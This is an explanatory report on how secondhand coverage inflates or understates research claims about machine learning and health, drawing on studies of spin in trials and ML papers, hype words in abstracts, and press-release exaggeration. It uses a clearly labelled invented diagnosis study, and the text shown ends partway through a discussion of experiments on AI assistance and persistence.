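# How Secondhand Tech Coverage Inflates and Distorts Machine Learning Research Claims

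## What a machine learning claim contains and the route it travels

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns its behaviour from data, unlike older programs, which followed rules written by a person. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested named language models on applied tasks. Hardly anyone outside the field reads such papers. Most people hear of a result through a press release, a news story, a post or a chatbot's summary, each of which rewrites an earlier text.

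Some rewriting is unavoidable because the originals are long and technical. But research results hold only under certain conditions, and a shorter text has less room to state them. Leaving them out can make AI look more capable than the evidence shows (inflation) or less capable (understatement). Much of the careful work measuring these omissions has been on health research. Machine learning adds complications because its models change every few months and its researchers often publish before peer review.

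### The parts of a claim

Suppose a university team posts the following result. The study, the model and the numbers are all invented.

> Model M (March release, reasoning on, no web search) named the correct diagnosis in 86% of 500 written cases. Twenty general practitioners, working without reference tools, named it in 74%.

The first part of a claim is the model and its version. A developer usually sells several models under one family name, at different prices and strengths, and revises them without much notice. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of 72 papers on the security of language models, therefore asks researchers to give the exact identifier (its example is o4-mini-2025-04-16), the date, and whether they used the public website or the programming interface, and to limit their conclusions to the models they tested. A class-level claim is a statement about "AI" or "LLMs" in general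 that rests on tests of particular models.

A model's result also depends on its settings and tools, which can matter as much as the choice of model. "Reasoning on" means that the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Web search is a tool, and "scaffolding" is surrounding software that lets a model work through a job in several rounds. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the effect of these choices with SWE-bench Verified, a coding test on which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks at its highest settings. They estimate that nine downgrades, such as less reasoning and no tools, would lower that to about 10%. This figure is only a sketch, because they measured three of the nine steps directly and estimated the rest, and several steps also swap in an older model. Their finding that papers seldom report the settings is more solid. Among papers whose full text they could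 read, 18.4% gave the date of the test, and 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. A journalist who wants to include these conditions may therefore not find them in the paper.

The 500 cases and the scoring rule together make up a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent some task or ability and that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric here summarizes successes and failures as the share of correct diagnoses. Inferring ability from performance on the dataset requires care, because a written case supplies the symptoms and test results that a doctor in a clinic would first have to obtain. A model that diagnoses 86% of the cases correctly would not necessarily do the same for 86% of patients.

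A score also needs a comparison. Without the doctors' 74%, a reader cannot tell whether 86% is impressive or whether the cases were easy. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist drawn from more than 50 news articles, warns that comparisons with human skill suggest an equal contest and hide the narrow settings in which AI tools work. Who the humans were and what they could use are as much a part of the result as the model version.

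The fewer the test cases, the more chance could have moved the score. With 500 cases, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 86% is about 83% to 89%; with 50, it would be about 76% to 96%. The doctors' score is less certain than the model's because it comes from 20 people, and another 20 might have scored several points higher or lower.

The last step is peer review, in which independent experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The invented study is a preprint, a paper posted publicly before that check. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everyone Else Does It* that preprint servers screen only for problems such as plagiarism and offensive content, and usually post a paper within days. They interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, and nine described preprinting as a norm of their community. They also cite an estimate that about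 77% of the computer science preprints on arXiv, the field's main server, eventually reach a peer-reviewed venue. Calling a paper a preprint therefore means that nobody has yet vouched for the work, not that the work is bad.

### The route

The textbook route starts with a preprint. The university then issues a press release, which presents the result to journalists and usually quotes the researchers. If a company did the work, it may instead announce the result itself in a post, video or message, with or without a paper. Reporters write news stories from these, and readers share the stories on social media. Aggregator sites and feeds collect, shorten or repost the stories. Content farms also use them to mass-produce cheap articles, now often machine-written, to earn advertising money. Chatbots and search engines condense whatever they retrieve into a few lines, and a reader or an official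 acts on those. Distortion can enter at any of these points, and researchers have measured it in press releases.

Many claims reach the public without passing through a journalist. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, matched 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019 against news coverage and Twitter posts. News outlets covered 3.3% of the papers and Twitter users 27.5%. Only 9.8% of the papers that reached Twitter also reached the news. Because the data cover all of science and end before ChatGPT, the exact shares are a poor guide to machine learning today. But scientists surely still share research directly, as the study identified 477,000 who posted about papers themselves.

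Research claims can reach officials through even fewer intermediate steps. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that people and organisations cite when they comment on proposed AI rules. Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. That share will probably rise, since many of the preprints were recent.

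A company may announce a result months before it releases a paper, or never write one. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that science fiction and press coverage shape how researchers describe their own systems, and that those descriptions then influence later coverage.

### Spin, exaggeration, hype and the kinds of distortion

In this report, a qualifier is a condition that limits a claim, such as "without reference tools". A caveat is an explicit statement of what a study does not show, such as "we did not test the model on real patients".

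In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) count a statement in a retelling as exaggerated if it goes beyond what the original paper says. They note that the original paper may itself be wrong or overstated. A news story that faithfully repeats an overblown paper therefore counts as free of exaggeration.

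Catalog of Bias' *Spin bias* defines spin broadly as distorted interpretation of results, whether favourable or unfavourable, intended or not. A narrower sense is more useful here. It covers reporting that makes results look stronger than they are, again regardless of intent. A paper can contain spin without a single false statement if it leads with a minor success and buries the main failure.

Thais defines AI hype as performance claims, capability narratives or system descriptions that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Her example is calling a high score on a multiple-choice test "language understanding". Under this definition, researchers can produce hype in their own papers, and a retelling can repeat it without adding any exaggeration.

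Six kinds of distortion recur in coverage of machine learning:

- A dropped qualifier. In October 2025 arXiv announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review. The Decoder, an AI news site, kept the limit and noted that regular research papers were unaffected. Leave out "review articles and position papers", and the notice becomes an end to preprints in computer science.
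- Correlation turned into cause. Programmers who use an AI assistant may finish more work because of the assistant, or because the fastest programmers adopted it first. A headline that says the assistant "boosts output" has picked one explanation. Benchmark tests rarely invite this error; studies of how people use AI often do.
- One model turned into "AI". This is the class-level claim again, and it need not wait for a journalist: Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their collection already make one.
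- A changed comparison. Doctors without reference tools become "doctors", or an older version of the same product becomes "rival systems".
- An old result presented as current. A paper may appear a year after its tests, and people go on citing it for years. By then the frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, are different systems.
- Human motives ascribed to software. Technical vocabulary makes this easy. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, traces "learn" to a 1959 paper on a program that played checkers, and points out that a person who hallucinates is presumably thinking, while researchers do not agree that a "hallucinating" language model is. A reporter can quote the researchers' own words correctly and still leave readers with the wrong picture.

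*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares findings from papers in four disciplines with versions of the same findings in news stories and tweets. People with degrees in each field judged the differences across 800 pairs. In computer science, 18.5% of the retellings strengthened the causal claim and 43.5% expressed more certainty than the paper. The retelling was more general than the original in 42.9% of pairs and more specific in 30.4%. These figures suggest that retelling changes findings in more than one direction, but they are rough because the judges often disagreed, and they are for computer science as a whole, not machine learning alone.

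*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language (2025)* also found a mixed pattern, using automatic classifiers on 1.1 million pairs of findings. Journalists tended to play down findings from a paper's abstract and overstate those from its limitations section. Scientists may write more boldly in an abstract than in a list of limitations, which could explain part of that gap.

### An invented result, retold

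Here is the Model M study again, on its way through the usual stages. All the wording is invented.

| Stage | Wording | What the rewrite removed |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | "On 500 written cases, Model M (March release, reasoning on, no web search) named the correct diagnosis in 86%. Twenty general practitioners, working without reference tools, named it in 74%." | Nothing |
| Press release | "In a new preprint, Model M reached the right diagnosis in 86% of 500 cases, against 74% for 20 practising doctors." | The version and settings; the written format; the ban on reference tools |
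| News story | "An AI system diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors in a new study, by 86% to 74%." | The model's name; the number of cases and of doctors; the preprint status |
| Social media post | "AI is now better than doctors at diagnosis, 86% to 74%." | The fact that this was one study |
| Aggregator's headline | "AI better than doctors at diagnosis" | The scores |
| Chatbot's summary | "AI outperforms doctors." | The task |

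The numbers that remain in each version are correct, and an editor could defend most of the cuts as ordinary shortening. The most damaging cut is the removal of "without reference tools" from the press release. Doctors look things up at work, so a test that forbids it doesn't measure their usual practice, and the ban may account for part of the 12-point gap. A reporter who never opens the preprint has no way to restore the phrase. The news story then adds an error by changing "cases" to "patients", which implies that a reading exercise took place in a clinic. The social media post presents the result of a single test as a general fact about the present. The chatbot's sentence is so broad that it could describe a study of any model, in any year, on any part of a doctor's job.

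The same cuts can make AI look weaker than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, tested with reasoning off, no tools and no web search. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Some real coverage also understates what AI can do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds unjustified claims about the limits of language systems in the research literature too, while stressing that hype is just as real. A reader who saw both invented headlines in one week would think they contradicted each other, although they concern different models tested under different conditions.

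A striking claim can also be accurate. If a later model beat doctors who had all their usual tools, on real patients, in a careful trial, "AI outperforms doctors" would be a blunt but fair headline. The Model M study does not support the same headline. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would have to check the papers for what the doctors were allowed to use.

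## How papers overstate their own results

The Model M preprint reported its result fairly, and the distortion began with the press release. Many real papers claim more in the title and abstract than their results support, so journalists start from an overstated result.

### Spin in reports of clinical trials

A clinical trial usually has one primary outcome, such as survival after a year, which its designers chose as the measure for judging the treatment. If chance could easily explain the difference between the treated and untreated patients, the result is statistically nonsignificant, and the trial has not shown that the treatment works. Authors can still present such a result as good news, which is called spin. For example, a new drug might not lengthen patients' lives, but those who took it might report less pain. The abstract might then open with the pain scores and call the drug "a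 promising option."

Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, defined spin as any way of reporting, whatever the motive, that highlights a treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or that distracts the reader from nonsignificant results. Many later researchers adopted this definition. From 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006, Boutron and colleagues kept the 72 that had a clear primary outcome and a nonsignificant result on it. Two readers then examined each report with a standard form.

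| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract, results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text, results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50%) |

Spin was most common in the conclusions of the abstract, which hurried readers read first. These percentages come from trials with disappointing results, where the temptation to spin is greatest, so they don't show how common spin is in medical papers in general. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 58% figure is wide, from 46% to 70%.

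*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of spin. Across five measurements of trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, the median share of abstracts with spin was 60.5%. For trials of all kinds, the figures ranged from under 10% to over 80%, partly because researchers defined spin in different ways.

Lack of space, the usual excuse for a misleading abstract, explains only some of this. In the same kind of trial, Chiu and colleagues found a median of 60.3% for the main text, where authors had more room. Still, abstracts do omit unfavorable results. In one set of 43 wound-care trials, 32 reports gave at least one nonsignificant outcome in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract. Even clinicians with experience of trials rated a cancer treatment as more beneficial after reading an abstract with spin than after reading one without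 it, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

### Machine-learning prediction studies

The same test is hard to apply to machine learning papers because their authors seldom name a primary outcome in advance. In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (2023), Dhiman, Ma and colleagues adapted the test to review 62 studies from January to September 2019 that used machine learning to predict outcomes such as a cancer patient's chance of survival. They excluded studies of images and genes, so most of the models used ordinary patient records and were far simpler than a chatbot.

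The reviewers checked whether each paper's results matched its methods section, whether the abstract matched the main text, and whether the authors had squashed the axes of their charts. They also looked for strong words, such as "novel", "accurate" and "superior", and judged whether the evidence justified them. The evidence did not justify them in 35 of the 62 papers (56%), and 17 papers had such a word in the abstract. In 15 papers (24%, although the review's abstract gives 27%), the results did not match the methods, usually because the authors had added an analysis they had not described there.

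Comparisons between models were a particular weakness. Of the 36 studies that developed more than one model, 32 compared them in the discussion. None of the 32 had listed the comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients were needed to detect a real difference. Twelve reported that machine learning had outperformed regression, the standard statistical method. Dhiman and colleagues found that such comparisons were often unfair because they set a flexible model against a basic version of regression, without using the options that would have made regression more flexible too.

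Thirty-two studies also compared their model with one published by other researchers, but only one study formally tested the two against each other. The rest set their own score beside the one in the older paper. Of the 32 studies, 19 declared their own model better.

The choice of measure also made the models look better. Most comparisons scored discrimination, which is how well a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones. Adding ten percentage points to every predicted risk would not change the ranking or the score, but the model would then overstate the danger to patients. A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with actual outcomes, would reveal the problem. Only four of the 32 studies that compared their own models reported both calibration and discrimination. Eleven of the 62 papers named use in clinical practice as the next step, but none of those eleven had evaluated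 whether the model would be useful there.

No standard tool exists for detecting spin in prediction studies, so the reviewers called these practices "highly suggestive of spin" and did not conclude that every paper contained it. It is also partly a matter of judgement whether the evidence justifies the word "superior". The papers are seven years old, and the exact rates are weak evidence about research on language models. The problem of unfair comparisons applies more readily to that research, since any team can tune its own system carefully and run a rival's at default settings.

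### AI against doctors, 2010 to 2019

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined the kind of claim that the Model M example imitates. It covered 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared how well doctors and deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) read medical images. Of the 81 abstracts, 61 described the AI as at least comparable to the doctors, including 23 that called it superior. Only two described it as not superior.

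The tests behind these abstracts were modest. Only six of the 81 studies tried the software in a working clinic, and the typical comparison group contained four experts. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 studies as having a high risk of bias. Yet only nine abstracts, and none of the 23 that claimed superiority, stated that the software still needed prospective trials, in which researchers follow new patients from the start. Seven papers said that doctors could use the algorithm now, although only two of those algorithms had been tested in a real clinic.

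The software may well have matched the doctors on those images, so a favourable comparison is not spin in itself. Failing to mention that a trial is still needed is the more serious fault, as two randomised trials in the same review show. One AI system for childhood cataracts had diagnosed 98% of cases correctly in an earlier, non-randomised test. In a randomised trial with 350 patients at eye clinics, its accuracy was 87%, against 99% for senior consultants. But in the other trial, with 1,058 patients, doctors who used an AI system during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it. Nobody could have known before the trials which system would do well, so a statement in the abstract that a trial was needed would have been correct for both.

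This review's search ended before chatbots existed in their present form, so its results can't be used to judge how AI compares with doctors today.

### Claims to be "state of the art"

Most machine learning papers compare systems, and authors often call the winner "state of the art". *Position* (2026), a paper about that phrase, finds that most comparisons between top models lack the statistical support the phrase implies. Many systems with the best average score do not win consistently, do not beat their rivals by a meaningful margin, or lose first place after a minor change to the test.

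In an invented example, System A averages 71.2 across ten datasets and System B averages 70.9, but B scores higher on six of the ten. A's developers can truthfully say it has the higher average. If they write "state of the art", most readers will assume A is the better system. *Position* recommends plainer wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with the share of datasets on which the system won and the size of the gain. The class-level claims that Gringras and Salahshoor counted in abstracts go beyond the evidence in another way.

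### Promotional words in NeurIPS abstracts

In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) used software to count what they call sensational language in the abstracts of 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Their count covers nine categories, including importance, novelty, rigour and scale. The total rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per 100 between 2015 and 2024, or from about two words to between three and four in a 200-word abstract. Words for novelty became 2.2 times as common, and words for scale became three times as common.

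Rangarajan and Krishnan also ran the same count on arXiv papers outside machine learning, where the rate rose more slowly. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) reached a compatible result in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, which tracked 139 "hype terms" across 17 million papers. Use of these terms has grown since 2000 in all 23 fields they examined, and computer science has overtaken business as the field that uses them most.

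Both teams suspect that AI writing assistants contribute to the trend. In the NeurIPS study, the gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after late 2022, when such assistants became widely available. Rangarajan and Krishnan consider this consistent with assistants amplifying hype, and they doubt that better tools alone will correct the trend. They asked six language models to rate the abstracts for readability. The models rated recent abstracts as more readable, but traditional formulas based on features such as sentence and word length scored them as harder to read.

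Cunningham and colleagues scored individual abstracts in four fields for 300 words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "showcases". The top-scoring quarter contained about 30% more hype terms than the bottom quarter. This is a correlation, and authors who like to promote their work may simply be quicker to use a chatbot. The two measures may also overlap, because some of the chatbot words, such as "groundbreaking" and "prowess", are themselves promotional. Chatbots may have sped up the rise in hype, but it began years before ChatGPT.

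A paper can use promotional words without making false claims. The word list that Cunningham and colleagues used came from research on health grants and includes "robust", "efficient" and "novel". In machine learning, a "robust" model is one that keeps working when its inputs change, so more research on robustness would raise the count even if researchers boasted no more than before. A method described as "novel" may also be new. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) defines hype as hyperbolic or subjective language that authors use to glamorize, promote, embellish or exaggerate their research. It gives formal guidelines to help people decide whether an adjective in a grant application is hype, because a word list alone cannot determine that.

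The count also misses overstatements made in plain words. "AI outperforms doctors", the last and worst version of the Model M result, contains no promotional adjective. The growth in NeurIPS abstracts is good evidence that authors have changed their style, but weak evidence that they now exaggerate more.

Measuring exaggeration requires comparing each claim with the evidence for it. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a way to do this for papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another large conference. Language models extract the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction and score them against the rest of the paper, with the peer reviewers' comments as extra context. The project assumes that such claims are rarely false outright but often go further than the evidence. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) includes a simpler method, prompting a model to rate overclaiming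 in an abstract from 1 to 10. Both methods rely on the judgement of language models, and the readability ratings above are a reason to be cautious about that judgement.

### Causal language in social science

Authors also turn correlations into causes, as in the example of the programmers and their AI assistants. The risk is high in cross-sectional studies, which collect data at a single point in time. From one survey of workers, authors can conclude that chatbot use "is associated with" job satisfaction, but not that it "increases" satisfaction.

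Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and three colleagues measured how often social scientists overstate causality. They analysed almost 200,000 articles and found causal language in 46%, according to *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an October 2026 university news item from the Annenberg School for Communication. The item also reports that the problem has grown substantially over two decades, and that chatbots asked to simplify research often make correlations sound even more causal.

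Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes the method of the paper, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August. The team searched five databases for articles that used terms for cross-sectional methods, then removed any with repeated measurements or a design that might support a causal conclusion. GPT-4o, a language model, labelled a sample of titles and abstracts, and experts checked the labels. The researchers used those labels to train a smaller model, which classified all 194,631 articles. By this count, the share with causal language stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and passed 60% by 2024. That year, it ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research. The rate was higher in more prestigious journals, at 54.4% in those above the median rank and 43.3% in those below it.

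These figures could be too low or too high. GPT-4o missed some causal language, which would make the true rate higher. But when two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious journals, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional, so some authors may have had better grounds for causal wording than a cross-sectional study provides. The 46% also applies only to cross-sectional studies, not to social science as a whole.

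According to Silicon Canals, researchers compared the abstracts and full texts of 100 articles, 25 of which made an unhedged causal claim in the title or abstract. All 25 repeated the claim in the body, so careless abstracts don't fully explain the overstatement.

The 46% figure does not apply to machine learning benchmark papers. It is more relevant to research on how AI affects jobs, schools and mental health, much of which uses the same kind of survey.

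### Why authors do it

Common explanations for overstated results are crowded conferences, preprints that make abstracts public immediately, and social media, which rewards bold claims. All three are plausible, but none has much direct evidence.

Machine learning has become crowded. NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024, and reviewers may each face dozens of submissions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that authors exaggerate to compete for reviewers' limited attention, but they add "perhaps" and do not test the idea. Rangarajan and Krishnan come closest to a test. They argue that growth alone cannot explain why machine learning abstracts have become so much harder to read, because other arXiv fields grew at a comparable rate but their readability fell more slowly. However, the caption to their chart describes growth in those fields as slower. Their argument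 is also about readability, so it does not show whether crowding encourages promotional language.

Authors evidently don't need preprint servers or social media to overstate their results. The trial reports that Boutron's team examined came out in December 2006. Twitter had launched that year, and medRxiv, the main preprint server for medicine, opened in 2019. More than half of the abstracts still had spin in their conclusions, and peer review at medical journals had not prevented it.

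Preprints and social media could still make overstatement worse. A preprint reaches readers before any reviewer can object to the word "superior". Yang and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of scientists posting about papers, and these scientists have a reason to write abstracts that suit a short post. Because arXiv keeps every version of a paper, researchers could compare abstracts before and after peer review to see whether the claims shrink. Without that comparison, they can only guess how preprints affect how boldly machine learning authors write.

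Chiu and colleagues pooled the available studies and could not establish a link between industry funding and spin. Of the 81 studies comparing AI with doctors, 47 had purely academic funding and nine purely commercial. Academics also have career incentives to overstate their results. Dhiman and colleagues argue that the label "machine learning" now helps researchers publish papers and win grants. They suggest that this may be why researchers increasingly apply it to logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates the current interest in machine learning.

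## Press releases and company announcements

In the invented Model M example, the press release omitted the phrase "without reference tools". Sumner and colleagues measured how often press releases about health research go beyond the papers they describe, and whether news stories then do the same.

A study of clinical trials gives some reason to think that journalists take the blame for other people's wording. It covered 70 press releases and 41 news stories, and found only four cases in which the news contained spin that was absent from the paper's abstract.

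### Health releases from 20 British universities

The team collected the 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 about published studies with possible relevance to human health. They matched each release to its peer-reviewed paper and to any news stories about the study, 668 in all. Some releases led to ten stories and many to none. Coding one paper with its release and stories took three to four hours. A second person repeated the coding for about a quarter of the releases and papers and a fifth of the stories, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

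The coders rated advice on four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader or the public. If a paper recommended that doctors consider a treatment and the release told readers to ask for it, the coders counted the release as exaggerated.

The team rated claims about cause on a seven-level scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the weak end, and "might increase", "can increase" and "increases" are progressively stronger. The team used the scale only for observational studies, in which researchers watch what people do without assigning them to groups. The coders took the main claim of each release or story from its headline and first two sentences, then compared it with the paper's abstract and discussion.

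For research on animals, cells or simulations, the coders checked whether the release or story drew conclusions about people that were not in the paper. For example, a sentence about "a pregnant woman's stress" would count if the study had used rats and the paper's conclusions were only about rats.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
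|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% of 213 | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| Animals or cells to humans | 36% of 105 | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |

An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, there were about 4.3 exaggerated stories for every story that was not. When the release did not exaggerate, there were about 0.2. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 20, although exaggerated stories were only about four and a half times as common (81% against 18%). The interval for animal research is very wide because only 48 releases on such work led to any news.

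Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the releases. The coders did not judge whether the stronger wording was scientifically justified, and some papers may be too cautious. Sumner and colleagues doubt that this happens often, since authors under pressure to publish have little reason to undersell their work.

Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. Releases with exaggerated advice led to news 59% of the time, against 52% for the others. The figures were 57% and 50% for causal claims, and 50% and 43% for animal research. Chance could explain each of these gaps, but the study was too small to rule out a real benefit. The interval for advice runs from 6 percentage points less coverage to 21 points more. Adding a caveat did not seem to reduce coverage. Releases with a caveat about cause got into the news 69% of the time, compared with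 51% for those without one, although few releases contained such a caveat.

### Why the association does not prove that releases cause exaggerated news

Suppose a paper reports that people who drink more coffee have fewer strokes. A press officer could write the obvious headline, "Coffee prevents strokes," and so could a reporter who had read only the paper. The release and the story would then exaggerate in the same way without one having influenced the other. Some papers are easy to exaggerate, whoever writes about them, and an observational study cannot separate that from the effect of the release.

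Sumner and colleagues say this themselves. They also point out that journalists rely heavily on releases, as the quotes and study details in their own sample suggest. This makes a causal link likely, but its size is unknown. The odds ratio of 20 would be a poor estimate of how much exaggeration a more careful press office could prevent.

The coverage result has a similar weakness. Press officers may use stronger language for duller studies and careful language for studies that would make the news anyway, which would hide any extra coverage that exaggeration brings. To test for this effect, researchers need to compare releases about the same study that differ only in wording.

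### Repeating the study

Bratton and colleagues (2019), a team that included Sumner, repeated the study with releases from the same 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. They found 890 relevant releases and took up to 20 from each university, for a sample of 348. This time two people coded everything.

The result for causal claims was almost identical. Stories exaggerated 82% of the time when the release did and 16% when it did not, an odds ratio of about 24. The link also held for animal research (72% and 9%), but the share of releases that exaggerated in this way fell from 36% to 21%. From May 2014, during the second sample period, most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about animal research, including in their press releases. The team thinks this probably explains the fall.

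The 2011 finding on advice did not hold up, so it is much less secure than the other two. Stories contained exaggerated advice 49% of the time when the release did and 60% when it did not, a difference that chance could explain. The definition of exaggeration may be the problem. If a study links chocolate with less disease, a responsible press officer might add that readers should not eat too much of it. The coders had to count that advice as exaggeration because it was not in the paper.

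Exaggerated releases again did not get significantly more coverage, and Bratton and colleagues conclude that exaggeration appears to bring no benefit. That is a little stronger than their data allow. Exaggerated releases were covered slightly more often in all six comparisons across the two studies, by 1 to 12 percentage points. The comparisons overlap, so they are not six separate confirmations, but they are compatible with a small advantage. A Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues summarise, did find an advantage, with exaggerated releases 1.5 times as likely to be picked up (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04).

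They also describe an experiment that avoids the problem of comparing different studies. Researchers gave trainee journalists sets of releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither affected which stories the trainees chose, and the trainees said they chose mainly for the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Trainees in an experiment are not working editors, but the result fits the British data, so exaggeration probably gains a press office little or no extra coverage.

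Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) report in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that press releases from journals follow much the same pattern as those from universities.

### A trial that changed the releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested the causal question directly. Nine UK press offices, working for journals, universities and funders, sent the team their health releases just before publication. The researchers assigned 312 releases at random to one of four groups:

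- In 64 releases, they suggested wording for the headline and main claim that matched the evidence. Observational studies got "may" or "is linked to", and experiments got direct causal language.
- In 79, they added a sentence on whether the study could establish cause, such as a warning that it was observational.
- In 80, they did both.
- In the remaining 89, they changed an irrelevant word, such as "beverage" to "drink".

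The press office could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The team then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release had been in.

Researchers can analyse such a trial in two ways. The first is to compare the groups as assigned, whether or not the press office took the advice. This keeps the benefit of randomisation, because only chance decided which releases were in which group. The second is to compare releases by what they finally contained. This reflects what journalists read, but it brings back the original problem, since careful press officers may differ from careless ones in other ways.

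| Outcome in news stories | Groups as assigned: with and without the suggestion | Releases as issued: with and without the careful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% and 60% (not significant) | 67% and 39% |
| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% and 10% (not significant) | 20% and under 1% |

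In the randomised comparison, the only significant effect was a small one on headlines. It came from the group that received both changes, in which 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% for the unchanged releases and 49% for those with new wording alone. The trial was too small to test reliably whether the two changes work better together.

The result was weak because many press offices were already writing carefully before the researchers suggested anything, and they rejected many of the suggestions they received. As a result, 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups with suggested wording, compared with 82% in the groups without it. A nine-point difference between releases was unlikely to produce a large difference in the news. Adams and colleagues suggest that offices willing to join such a trial may already have been changing their habits. In *Causal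 overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report a wider fall in causal overstatement after 2014, but a comparison over time cannot show what caused it.

The larger differences in the right-hand column probably reflect some influence of releases on news. The result for caveats is the most persuasive, because news stories almost never contained a caveat unless the release did, and reporters are unlikely to have written the same sentence independently. But even when the release included a caveat, 80% of the stories left it out.

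Careful wording did not detectably reduce news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got coverage whether or not the team had suggested more accurate claims. Of the releases with an added statement about cause, 53% got coverage, compared with 56% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The Berkeley case: what the experiments found

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had a chatbot running GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the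 last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, wrong answers carried no penalty, and pay did not depend on performance.

The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The results below are for the last three questions, after access to the AI had ended.

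| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: AI group and control group | Skipped: AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% and 73% | 20% and 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The AI group gave significantly fewer correct answers in all three experiments. The evidence that they gave up more often is weaker. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They meant to exclude anyone who could not do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 41 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions than the remaining AI group.

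The team acknowledged this and fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The difference in skipping then shrank to three percentage points and was no longer significant. The remaining evidence comes from the third experiment, where the AI group skipped about 20 of 255 questions and the control group skipped two or three of 249.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the average in the second experiment hides a difference between users. The 61% who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers skipped 13% of the final questions, compared with 5% among those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted quick answers may also have been quicker to skip questions. The researchers warn that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

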